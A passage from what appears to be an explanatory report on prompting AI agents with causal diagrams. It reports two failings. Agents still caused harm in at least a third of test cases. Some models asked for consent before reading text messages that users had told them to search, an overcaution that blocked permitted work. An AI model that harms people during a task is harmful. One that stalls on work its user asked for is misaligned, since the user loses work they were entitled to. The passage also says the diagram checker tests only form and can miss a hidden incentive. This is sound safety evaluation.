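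The diagrams helped every model, but each still caused the harm in at least a third of cases. In a test with agents that operate a phone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 86% of high-risk tasks when it used a diagram. With diagrams, however, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed up to 14% fewer low-risk tasks, mainly because they asked for consent before reading text messages, even when the user had told them to look something up in a message. On a third test, AgentHarm, which includes many openly harmful requests, the diagrams improved only slightly on existing safety prompts.

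These scores measure what the agents did, not whether their diagrams were accurate. A diagram could help by getting the model to reason about consequences, even if some of its arrows were wrong. Such a diagram is good enough for a prompt, but not for a proof that an incentive is absent. The checking program tests only the diagram's form, so it would accept a diagram of the recommender with no arrow from opinions to hours.
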